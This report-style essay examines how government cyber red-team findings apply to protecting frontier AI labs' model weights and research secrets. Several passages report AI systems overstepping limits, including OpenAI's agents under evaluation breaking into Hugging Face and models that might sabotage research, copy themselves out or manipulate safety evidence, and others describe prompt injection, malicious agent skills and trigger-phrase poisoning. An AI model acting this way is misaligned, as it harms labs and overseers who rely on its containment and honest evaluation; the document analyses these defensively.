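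Attackers have begun to tamper with agents. FDD (2026), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a security firm's study of ClawHub, a public marketplace where people download extra skills for their agents. The firm found that 824 of about 10,700 skills, or nearly 8%, were malicious. Some opened a back door that gave its creator access to everything the agent could reach. FDD also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. The 8% is not an estimate for labs, which may forbid their agents to use public marketplaces, but any agent that reads outside material could encounter a hidden instruction.

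In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab therefore also has to consider what its agents may do when no outsider has tampered with them. The SL5 draft classes a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the lab's systems as a kind of insider threat. It expects defences against foreign states to cover much of this danger, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to it. In the draft's design, agents run experiments with limited privileges in confined environments outside the enclaves.

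Government testers are still working out how to assess such systems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program held three working groups on methods and tools for testing AI, and took part in a Navy event that matched AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on securing AI systems, with examples that include single agents and groups of agents working together, according to ExecutiveGov. Labs may eventually be able to use findings from this work, but they have to reconsider the older results one at a time.

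CISA's phishing result is the hardest to apply. The earlier calculation assumed that each recipient decides independently, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. If a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of fooling the model, and all 20 agents at a lab run on that model and respond identically, the chance that at least one obeys is 5%, compared with 64% for 20 independent people. But if one agent obeys, all 20 do. An attacker who can buy access to the same model could also practise until some wording works, which CISA's testers could not do against a security product they had failed to discover. The general finding that someone inside will fall for a trick may hold for agents, but the rates measured on people are not a useful guide to how often it will happen.

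Some detection methods may stop working. Operator B's defenders spotted an administrator's stolen key because the red team used it at unusual hours, but an agent has no usual hours. An agent may also routinely open hundreds of files in a few minutes, which would be a warning sign in a person. But a lab can record every command an agent runs and restrict it to one task, which few employees would accept. A stolen agent credential might therefore be easier to notice than a stolen employee credential, provided the lab has defined each agent's job narrowly. Checking this would require a test in which red teamers used an agent's credentials without the lab's defenders knowing.

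The evidence on stolen credentials, such as the private keys at Operator B, probably applies. A second login code protected one of Operator A's systems, but an agent that works overnight can't wait for a person to type a code, so engineers may give it a stored key instead. Keys that expire within minutes and open only one system would limit the damage. Without these limits, a lab that uses many agents could have far more usable keys for an attacker to steal than either operator had.

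Insider controls depend most on the user being human. Background checks, interviews and reports of conflict at work help an employer judge a person, but an agent has no employment history or foreign contacts to investigate. Its developer can test its behaviour, though a model may behave differently in a test than at work. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action protects against one dishonest employee because the second is unlikely to be part of the same plot. Two agents running on the same model don't provide that protection, because a hidden instruction that fools one may fool the other. The SL5 draft avoids this problem for model weights by requiring at least one specially vetted person to help approve any operation on them.

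## A single asset worth a state's full effort

The SL5 draft would require help from a specially vetted person for any operation on a lab's weights. Most agencies would find that excessive for any file they hold, but it makes sense for a lab because a foreign state that stole the weights alone would have a working frontier model. The state may therefore send better attackers against a lab, and leave them in place for longer, than it would against an ordinary agency. When a red team fails to get into a lab, the lab has to ask how the testers compare with the attackers it should expect.

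### What the thief gets

The hackers who stole the State Department's email through Microsoft's service in 2023 had to search it for anything useful. A model's weights don't need to be searched, because together they are the finished product. A thief with enough computing power can run the model at once and train it further for his own purposes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, points out that he can do both without any research of his own. He does need nearly all the weights, because a model with only half of them would probably not run, whereas half of the State Department's messages would still have been valuable.

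A lab can't undo the theft of its model. Microsoft could retire its stolen signing key, and the federal agency that CISA tested could change its passwords, but a lab has no control over a copy on someone else's machines. The copy loses value as better models appear, perhaps within a year or two, but a state that wanted it for one purpose, such as writing attack software, could go on using it after that.

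Even the most capable states have few first-rate operators and a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws, and each use of a flaw risks revealing it. RAND's top tier of attackers therefore covers only a handful of operations. A frontier model might be worth one of them, though an average agency rarely would be. The chance of success can depend heavily on the attacker. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software around a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance (RAND, 2024). These figures are expert estimates, not test results.

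There is some evidence that capable attackers already target AI data centres. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-centre operators told the brothers that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to a leading American technology company. They also described a failed attack on another data centre that would have shut down the whole site for months. TIME does not name either company or specify what was stolen, and the brothers were arguing for tighter security. Their account does not establish that anyone has stolen weights from an AI data centre.

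### Secrets outside the weights

A lab's value is less concentrated than this account suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data. Among language models released from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months.

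Insights are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some are very small, and experts at a workshop for the study thought that even one as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Its 20 experts rated several that have little to do with computers, such as getting employees to talk, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

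An insight can be worth more than a model because a thief can use it repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would still have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers to train them. A thief without these could sell the insight to someone who had them.

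A recent discovery shows that a lab's most important secret can be hard to identify. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that American officials did not consider the danger immediate or widespread. An intelligence service would want such a method, which might fit in a short program or a few pages of mathematics. A lab that guarded only its weights could lose the method. The weights would also matter if the model that helped find one method could find others.

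Stolen weights also need chips to run on. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. A thief would not have to train the model, and a few hundred analysts or hackers could probably share a stolen one on a small fraction of 16,000 chips. A state that wanted the model to do AI research on a large scale would need far more. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power. The shortage therefore makes theft less useful for overtaking the American labs but hardly reduces its value for espionage.

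Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) covers a joint advisory in which CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI name six Chinese companies that have drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with their government's knowledge. The companies spread their requests across pools of paid accounts and hide their location behind resellers. Distillation gives a state an easier alternative to stealing the weights, which weakens the case that it would use its best operation to get them. But a rival can distil only a model that it can query, so a state would still have to steal something to copy a model that a lab keeps for internal use, such as the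 one in Anthropic's August risk report.

Government tests of how well an organisation guards one closely held store of data are therefore relevant to the weights, while tests of ordinary office networks are relevant to the insights. The insights sit in the same kinds of email, shared folders and laptops that red teams have been getting into for years. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, a chapter of the Pentagon test office's annual report for fiscal 2019, found that past breaches of defence contractors had exposed extensive information about several major weapons programmes, which an enemy could use against American systems and missions. The information was exposed because many companies held valuable design knowledge and some of them were poorly defended. Labs also share their work with cloud providers and data suppliers, so the finding applies to their insights. It is much less relevant to the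 weights, which a lab need not give to most suppliers.

The closest government parallel to a test of an AI lab is the multiyear assessment that found weaknesses exposing data in Air Force research. The assessors had far more time than an exercise allows. Outsiders can't tell whether the exposed data was scattered among researchers' files or held in a protected central store, though the office could clarify this in one unclassified sentence. The finding supports concern about a lab's insights if the data was scattered, and would be a warning about its model weights as well if the data came from a protected store.

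In fiscal 2019 DOT&E recommended that operational assessments of contractors' networks and "software factories", the systems on which they build software, become routine for critical programmes. Its fiscal 2025 report still recommended cyber assessments of software factories and supply chains. The repeated advice suggests that government testers have less experience with these targets than with office networks, and so have fewer findings to offer a lab. An attacker who controlled the equivalent systems at a lab could read its training code and perhaps alter it.

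### Red teams weaker than the attackers they imitate

DOT&E warned in fiscal 2019 of "a widening gap" between the Pentagon's red teams and the states they were supposed to imitate. Most teams worked at the level of a moderate threat or below, and none could routinely work at the level of an advanced state. The office listed eight certified red teams that year, but the skills of several had declined so far that it could no longer use them effectively. In most of the more than 60 cyber tests it monitored, which covered 36 weapons and other programmes, the simulated attackers were much weaker than an advanced adversary. DOT&E wrote that such tests may leave commanders with "a false sense of confidence".

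The problem persisted. In its report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E blamed persistent shortages of money and people for its limited ability to portray state attackers. A year later it expected that replacing the experienced operators it had lost would take many years, and it complained that the red teams had no steady supply of advanced tools. The introduction to the fiscal 2025 report calls for sustained investment in the means to imitate threats that use AI and other new technology, so the office evidently does not think its testers have caught up. The office itself has also lost capacity. Because a restructuring had left it short of staff, it did not observe an operational test of the military's medical software in the summer of 2025 or approve the final test plan.

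The finding that red teams are weaker than states carries over to AI labs, though the gap may be narrower at a rich lab, which can afford the experienced operators that the military has been losing. Money does less to solve the shortage of intelligence. Classification already keeps the Pentagon's own assessment teams from using all that is available, and a private company's testers will usually know less. Brianna Rosen argues that the labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise, according to Free Press Journal. A lab may also have trouble buying undisclosed software flaws as good as those a state uses, and a state can bribe or threaten people in ways that testers are not allowed to.

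A break-in is stronger evidence than a failed attempt, because the real attacker may be better than the testers. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report describes an earlier assessment of the system that issues the Pentagon's digital identity certificates, in which the office judged one component survivable and another not survivable "against moderate capability cyber threats". This careful wording leaves open how the survivable component would fare against a stronger attacker.

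A calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a lab is equally likely to have weak or strong defences. A state's best team would get into a weak lab 80% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, so its chance before any test is 45%. A moderate red team would get into a weak lab 40% of the time and a strong one 2% of the time. Suppose also that, once we know which kind of lab it is, one team's result tells us nothing more about the other's. If the moderate team tries and fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the lab is weak as

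0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.38.

The state's chance of getting in is then 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.1, or about 37%.

| Result of the test | Chance that the lab is weak | Chance that a state's best team would get in |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 45% |
| Moderate team fails | 38% | 37% |
| Team as good as the state's fails | 18% | 23% |
| Moderate team succeeds | 95% | 77% |
| Team as good as the state's succeeds | 89% | 72% |

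The moderate team's failure lowers the estimate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for a team as good as the state's. Its success raises the estimate slightly more than the better team's would, because a moderate team almost never gets into a strong lab. Government reports of successful break-ins are therefore useful to a lab even though the testers were weaker than a state. Reports that a command kept a red team out should reassure the lab much less, and it should be equally cautious when its own testers fail to get in.

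Limits on what testers may attack widen the gap further. The shortcomings DOT&E highlighted in fiscal 2025 include networks or subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing. If a lab excludes its most valuable systems from a test because an accident there would be expensive, even an excellent red team will learn little about what a state would care about most.

### What a campaign of months adds

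Time can make up for some lack of skill. DOT&E paid for six persistent operations in fiscal 2019 and found critical weaknesses that nobody had detected before. The system owners' repairs reduced the possible damage to missions. By fiscal 2023 the persistent teams were supporting seven commands, and the office planned to offer such operations to all of them every year.

Given months, a team can watch how administrators work, wait for one to make a mistake, and pause if someone becomes suspicious. In the six-month campaign of 2023, the three red teams each worked in assigned parts of the network. A state could similarly assign one group to a lab's offices, another to a supplier and a third to a data centre.

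DOT&E does not publish results from a short test and a long one on the same network, so outsiders can't measure how much the extra time contributed. The long campaigns may also get more careful planning. But the advantage of extra time has little to do with military networks in particular, so labs should expect a long campaign to find weaknesses that a short test misses. A state that wanted the weights badly enough would have no reason to stop after two weeks, and it could try again after being caught.

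According to DOT&E's fiscal 2019 chapter, most exercises and tests do not let red teams cause major damage. Persistent operations are still weaker than a real campaign in that respect. But a thief trying to copy data quietly would avoid causing damage, so the restriction matters less when testing whether model weights can be stolen than when testing a military headquarters. A rule against copying large amounts of data would matter, though.

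### How fast a terabyte can leave

To steal the weights, an attacker has to reach them and then move them out. RAND advises labs to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which leaves fewer routes out to watch. An outbound limit, which caps how fast data can leave those systems, sets the minimum time a theft would take.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up one terabyte, though a real model may be larger or smaller. Copying them out would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Testers who reached the weights on the first day of a two-week test and copied continuously at the slower rate would have 121 gigabytes by the end, or 12% of the model.

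A slow theft also gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 2% chance of noticing on each day that the copying continues, independently of other days. If d is the daily chance and T the number of days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − d)ᵀ.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied in two weeks | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
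| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | All | Nearly 100% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | All | 79% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 12% | 10% |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 1% | Practically none |

At 100 kilobytes a second, these defenders would stop nine in ten attempts at a full theft. But in a two-week test they would miss the copying three times in four, because they have a 2% chance of noticing it each day and 0.98¹⁴ is about 0.75. A reader told only that the red team copied data unnoticed for two weeks would think the lab's defences far worse than they are. At one gigabyte a second, the same defenders would be almost useless, because the copying would finish before anyone could react.

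When the limit is low, a test therefore has to establish more than whether the testers reached the weights. The testers also need to find out whether the limit covers every way out, including backups, links to other data centres and the connections that the cloud provider's staff use, and whether an administrator can raise it alone. If one administrator can raise it, an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, as CISA's testers did, could cut the transfer time from 116 days to 17 minutes. Finally, someone has to notice a small transfer that continues for weeks. An alarm based only on the size of each transfer would miss it, just as Operator B's filter missed the testers' mock secrets once they had cut the file into pieces.

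The thief may not need the full terabyte. Engineers often store weights with less precision to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. A copy a quarter of the size would take 29 days to send at 100 kilobytes a second, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 10% to 56%. The thief could also carry the weights out on a drive, which a limit on outbound traffic would not prevent. Findings from tests of physical security matter more at a lab with a low limit, because a thief there has more reason to steal the weights in person.

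A low limit on outgoing data is also hard to set for machines that answer customers. At about four bytes per token of text, 100 kilobytes a second allows 25,000 tokens a second. A popular service sending a million tokens a second would need at least 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in under three days. A lab can spread the service over many sites and cap each one, or watch for anything other than ordinary answers. An unreleased model with few users could sit behind a much lower cap, and it may also be the one a state most wants.

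Limits on outbound traffic do almost nothing to protect the lab's other secrets. A training program of 50,000 lines might take up 2 megabytes, which would leave in 20 seconds at 100 kilobytes a second. The Chinese companies have been distilling on the scale of a billion tokens of a model's answers, which is about 4 gigabytes, and the lab sends those answers out itself. Help Net Security reports signs of distillation such as accounts that are busy nonstop, but these signs are in customer records that a red team looking for a route to the weights might never touch.

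Government findings about data leaving a network need similar care. The federal agency failed to notice 8 gigabytes of odd traffic in one afternoon. That finding applies to a lab's source code and documents, because 8 gigabytes can hold a great deal of them. It applies to the weights only if the lab also has no limit on outbound data, or if the limit has a gap.

### Attackers and testers with AI

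The argument from concentration assumes that skilled attackers are scarce and that a state saves them for its most valuable targets. AI may be making them less scarce. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty targets around the world. According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 144*, the AI did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack programs and collecting passwords, and people made only four to six critical decisions. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and the group did not necessarily get into all thirty targets. Still, the case suggests that a state can now attack thirty organisations with the staff it once needed for a few. Ordinary agencies could then face some of the patient work once reserved for priority targets, and the difference between an agency's attackers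 and a lab's might shrink.

Anthropic could study this operation because the attackers were using its service. A state with stolen weights could run the same kind of operation on its own machines, where no developer would see it or shut it down. The weights are therefore valuable partly because a state could use them to break into other places, including other labs.

Red teams can use the same tools, and need them more because they have so few people. In fiscal 2019 DOT&E thought that semi-automated tools, which combine human judgement with the speed of AI, were the most promising way to meet the demand for tests. In fiscal 2023 its programme began a project to buy tools that automate the red teams' current tasks. A lab is better placed than the Pentagon to use AI this way, since it has its strongest models before any customer or thief does. It could have one of them spend months searching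 its own network for weaknesses, using computing power instead of scarce operators.

An AI red team would help most with the quantity of testing. A model that tries thousands of known techniques will find the open server that a tired tester missed, but the lab would still not know which secret methods a foreign intelligence service is holding back. Running such a model is also risky, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. Human testers generally follow their rules of engagement because they understand them and would lose their jobs otherwise. A lab that used an AI red team would also need technical barriers to contain it, which would limit what it could attack.

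AI agents that make thousands of requests a second, as the Chinese group's did, can shorten the search for a route to the weights from weeks to hours, though that much activity should be easier to notice than a careful person's. But they can't send the weights out faster than a hardware limit allows. A lab that expects attackers to improve quickly therefore has good reason to prefer a low limit on outbound data over defences that depend on the intruder being slow or unskilled.

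## No mission to assure: what counts as failure

Military testers mostly judge a cyber attack by whether the unit can still do its job, because a headquarters needs its machines to keep working. An AI lab could keep every machine working and still lose its most valuable secret. A cap on outbound data might help prevent that loss, but it would do little for a headquarters whose enemy wants to shut it down. Before applying a military result to a lab, a reader needs to know what the testers counted as failure.

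### From a mission to the machines behind it

The Pentagon calls this way of thinking mission assurance. The Department of Defense directive *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016) defines it as a process to protect or ensure the "continued function and resilience" of whatever the department needs for its essential work, including people, buildings, networks and supply chains. The U.S. Air Force (2026) repeated the phrase in its own instruction.

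A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), contains the method. Suppose a command's mission is to ship a brigade overseas within three weeks.

1. The command responsible, called the mission owner, lists the tasks that the mission requires, such as loading ships.
2. For each task it states what capability it needs, how much and under what conditions. The port might have to load 5,000 tonnes a day in wartime.
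3. The organisations that provide those capabilities trace them to particular assets, such as two cranes, a fuel pump and the cargo database.
4. They pick out the critical assets, meaning those whose loss would make the mission fail or seriously degrade it.
5. Assessors look for threats to those assets and weaknesses in them, and estimate how likely a loss is and how much damage it would do.
6. Officials decide whether to repair each weakness, plan around it or accept the risk, and then monitor the result.

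An asset can be critical for four reasons. It may have no substitute. It may belong to a group whose members are all needed, as when a port can't move enough cargo with fewer than four locomotives. Its only substitute may already be needed for another part of the mission. Or its substitute may be untested, in which case the department still treats the original as critical.

The mission owner decides how much risk is acceptable. Since 2022 the department has wanted a final decision within a year of the assessors' visit. For the most important assets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the head of the organisation or a deputy to sign the plans for reducing risk and coping with a loss.

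### How an intrusion becomes a late shipment

In the example, a red team might gain the ability to scramble the cargo database. In an exercise under DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, specialists on the attacking side would then estimate the resulting delay, perhaps two days, and the controllers would write it into the scenario. The commander's staff would have to find paper records, reroute cargo or report that the brigade will miss its date. The assessors would record whether the staff noticed the attack and whether the brigade still arrived on time.

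A commander can act on a result like that without knowing anything about databases. DOT&E also describes a case outside exercises, in which 16th Air Force asked the test office to assess the risks of extending a new office-technology service from a few Air Force bases to the whole department. The 16th Air Force commander used the assessment in deciding to approve the expansion.

The program carried out 16 assessments of mission effects during exercises in fiscal 2025, four of them at Indo-Pacific Command. The commands remained cautious about simulated attacks that might spoil the training and allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. A good score is therefore limited evidence even for the military, because it shows only that a command coped with a mild attack. Two years earlier, DOT&E had asked for a wider range of disruptive effects. It warned that an advanced adversary would probably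 degrade critical missions until forces learn to "fight through" attacks, meaning to carry on with the mission while an attack continues.

### A lab that passes the test and loses the weights

Scores for how well an organization keeps operating during an attack do not apply to the theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original. The lab can keep training models and serving customers while a foreign state runs the copy. The department defines its critical assets by "incapacitation or destruction", and copying the weights causes neither.

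The difference also affects DOT&E's fiscal 2023 finding that defenders were stopping red teams short of their goals more often. Suppose a red team reaches an important server on day 10 and plans to disrupt it on day 40, when the exercise starts. The defenders find the team on day 30 and remove it, which counts as a success in a military exercise. If the server had held a lab's weights and copying them took two days, a thief would have finished on day 12. The finding applies to weight theft only where the red team's objective was to copy data, and DOT&E's public summary does not separate those events from the rest.

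Findings about access are much less affected. A thief and a saboteur both have to get in, gain administrator privileges and avoid detection, so what CISA's testers learned about login systems and unread alerts applies to both.

Redundancy, the usual military remedy for a critical asset, can make a theft easier. An owner can take an asset off the critical list by, for example, setting up a second communications route in another place. A second copy of the weights similarly protects a lab against a fire or a destructive attack, but, like a second cloud provider, it gives a thief another place to look. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each site that holds a copy, independently of the others. With k sites, the chance that he can destroy every copy is 0.1ᵏ, while the chance that he can steal at least one is

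1 − 0.9ᵏ.

| Sites with a copy | Chance that the attacker can destroy every copy | Chance that he can steal at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% |

The percentages are invented, but the columns would move in opposite directions for any probability between 0 and 1. A lab needs some backup, because it would have to repeat the training run if the model were destroyed. After the second copy, each new one adds little protection against destruction but a good deal of exposure to theft. Advice to a military command to add a backup site should therefore not go to a lab unchanged.

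The right response to an intruder may differ too. A commander may keep a compromised network running because an operation depends on it. A lab that suspects someone is copying its weights should probably cut the connection at once, even if customers lose service for a day. A test that scored the lab by hours of uninterrupted service would penalize it for cutting the connection.

### Tracing back from the weights

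The first half of the method carries over well once the lab replaces the mission with a loss it wants to prevent. The lab could start with "an outsider has a usable copy of our best unreleased model" and work backwards. The weights are probably used in readable form for training, some research, safety testing and serving the model to staff. Each of these tasks runs on particular machines, which trust other systems, such as a login service, the software that installs updates, a store of encryption keys and the cloud provider's control plane.

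Where a military planner identifies critical assets by asking which single loss would stop the work, the lab has to ask which single compromise would expose the weights. Neither an encrypted backup of the weights nor its key is critical alone, because a thief needs both. If one administrator can reach both, that administrator's account is critical, even though the lab could operate without it. An inventory based on what keeps the service running might leave the account out.

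The rule about untested substitutes applies to labs almost unchanged. A lab may believe that an outbound limit would hold even if an intruder took over its login system. Until someone has tried to get round the limit in that situation, the lab should judge the login system as though the limit did not exist.

The department's timetable is too slow for a lab, however. The department repeats the full tracing exercise for each mission every three years and reviews the more important critical assets annually. If a lab replaced 10% of its access paths every month, the hypothetical rate used earlier, about 2% of the original paths would remain after three years.

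The military way of reporting is also worth copying. A chief executive learns very little from "The testers gained administrator rights on the login server." It would be more useful to report that the testers could have copied the unreleased model in nine days without anyone noticing, and that closing the gap would delay the next training run by two weeks. The chief executive can then approve the repair or formally accept the risk.

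In its cyber strategy, the Department of Defense also worries about theft, because losing enough sensitive information held by contractors could erode the military's advantage. DOT&E's multiyear assessment of Air Force research covered the period of competition before any fighting starts, and exposed data counted as a finding even though nobody had shut down a laboratory. Military testers can therefore treat a leak as a mission failure when the mission is research. A reader should check how the testers defined a system's mission before dismissing their result as one about disruption.

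### What the labs have undertaken to prevent

A lab has no commander to give it a mission. The nearest substitute is its published safety framework, in which it describes the catastrophes its models might cause and how it plans to prevent them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers theft of weights, unauthorised modification of a model, and sabotage by AI systems. All three matter to Anthropic because of the harm that might follow, such as a well-funded team using a stolen model to develop a new biological weapon. The policy's table of thresholds does not list interruption of service as a danger. The policy is therefore a better starting point than a military mission for deciding what should count as failure in a test of Anthropic.

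It is less useful as a promise, because Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or its own research staff, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest level on RAND's scale. For models that could replace its researchers, it also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include its "moonshot" security research and complete logs of AI development that it would search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It does not promise to reach SL4 by itself. The goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", and it will publicly grade its progress on them.

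Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 2.2 (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. That is a serious argument about racing, but stolen weights are just as dangerous even if it is right.

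Anthropic accepts the remaining risk itself, and in its risk reports it explains whether it believes a model's benefits justify the dangers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, helps choose the company's board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports and has had to approve the reviewers. This is a check on the quality of the reasoning, though the log lists no power to block a model. A commander who accepts a risk usually answers to a superior who wants the mission to succeed, but many of the people a stolen model might harm have no such connection to the lab.

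The log also records commitments that Anthropic missed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, among other small lapses, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, and few companies would have mentioned it. A change in May 2025, the month Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into force, mattered more for security. Anthropic had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from those the protections had to stop, and it widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders. It has since added more ways for employees to report suspected breaches of the policy.

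Two other developers have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied the protection of model weights to RAND's security levels. Both companies may have revised their frameworks since.

| | Loss the framework is meant to prevent | Who accepts the remaining risk | If a commitment slips |
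|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophe through misuse, stolen or modified weights, or sabotage by AI | The company, in published risk reports with some outside review | Public grading of goals and internal reporting of breaches; the company can revise the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, through misuse or loss of control; security controls count among the safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company decides; it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
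| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm from models past set capability levels, including through theft of weights | The company's own governance bodies | The company decides |

All three are the companies' own policies, so outside enforcement would have to come from laws or contracts. They also focus on harm to the public, but losing its commercial lead could hurt a company severely without causing a catastrophe. A state could steal a lab's training methods without causing any harm that these frameworks cover, so testers who worked only from a framework could overlook the research secrets that rivals want.

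None of the three contains a figure like the port's 5,000 tonnes a day. "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" comes closest, but it rests on expert judgement about attackers. A lab could set a measurable standard by requiring that no red team working for six months be able to remove a usable copy of the weights unnoticed. It would also need something safe for the testers to steal. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and a red team could try to steal those.

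### Labs with missions, and models that someone has altered

The contrast between labs and military units may be too sharp, since some labs now have missions of a kind. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The directive on mission assurance covers privately owned assets, and the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) applies its goals to military suppliers. If a command plans its operations with a lab's model, an interruption of that service is a mission failure in the ordinary military sense. The findings about fighting through attacks then apply almost unchanged, including the poor record of forces that had not practised working without their systems. A hospital or power company that relied on a model would be in a similar position.

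A model is less critical to a customer who can switch to another company's, but under the department's rule a substitute counts only after a test. Few office users would run that test, but anyone who uses a model for something urgent should find out whether a second one can do the work.

Tampering is a stronger challenge to the distinction between labs and military units. An attacker with access to the training process could alter a model so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, then gives wrong answers or writes insecure code. The service would keep running, as it would after a theft, but its users would act on bad information, like port staff working from a scrambled database.

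The attacker might not even need to break in. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The number barely changed between a small model and one about twenty times larger. The behaviour was harmless and the models were far smaller than a frontier model, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could plant something subtle in a leading one. But it suggests that a large training set gives less protection than one might expect.

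Military and civilian findings about access apply to tampering because an intruder with administrator rights can often change files as well as read them, as CISA's testers could at Operator B. Defences designed against theft help less. A limit on outbound data does not stop an attacker who only has to send a few files in, and fake weights catch only an intruder who looks for weights. The extra copies that make theft easier can help a lab recover from tampering. If it discovers the change, it can restore a clean version, as long as it kept one from before the attack and knows when the attack happened.

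Anthropic also has to consider its own models as possible saboteurs. It warns that models used widely inside an AI company could influence how the company trains their successors, and could manipulate the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe. The Army has begun to examine a related weakness in its own testing organisation. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E's programme and the Army's test command started assessing the organisation's buildings, networks and staff to make sure that systems and data stay protected throughout testing. The assessment was to continue into fiscal 2026, and no other service had done the same. If it shows that an intruder could alter test results, that would be directly relevant to a lab's safety evaluations, which are also on ordinary networks and which managers rely on when they decide whether to release a model.

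The military method carries over more completely to tampering than to theft. The lab names what the model must do, traces the data, code and people that could change it, lets testers make a harmless marked change, and records whether anyone notices before release. Estimating the change's effect is harder. Exercise controllers can estimate how late a ship will be if the cargo database fails, but nobody can yet predict with similar confidence what a small change to a model's weights would do across millions of conversations. A lab could therefore reasonably treat any undetected change as a failure, whatever it seemed to affect.

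## Private ownership: who may test, who sees the result and who must act

A lab that counts any undetected change to a model as a failure has set itself a strict standard, but can drop it whenever it likes. A military command has less freedom because Congress orders the tests, outsiders read the results, and a superior can tell the commander to fix the problems testers found. Some of the government's findings depend on that arrangement, especially the finding that commands almost always do better in later assessments. Before applying these findings to a private company, a reader needs to know who, if anyone, has those powers there.

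### Who gives the orders in government

Congress told the Pentagon to assess its commands' cyber defences. A commander negotiates the rules of engagement and can keep the testers away from a system he needs that week, but he can't end the testing altogether. Civilian agencies have even less say. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress let CISA hunt for threats on their networks with or without notice. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, can also issue directives that the agencies must follow. One from 2021 requires them to fix any flaw that CISA lists as already being used by attackers, by a date CISA sets.

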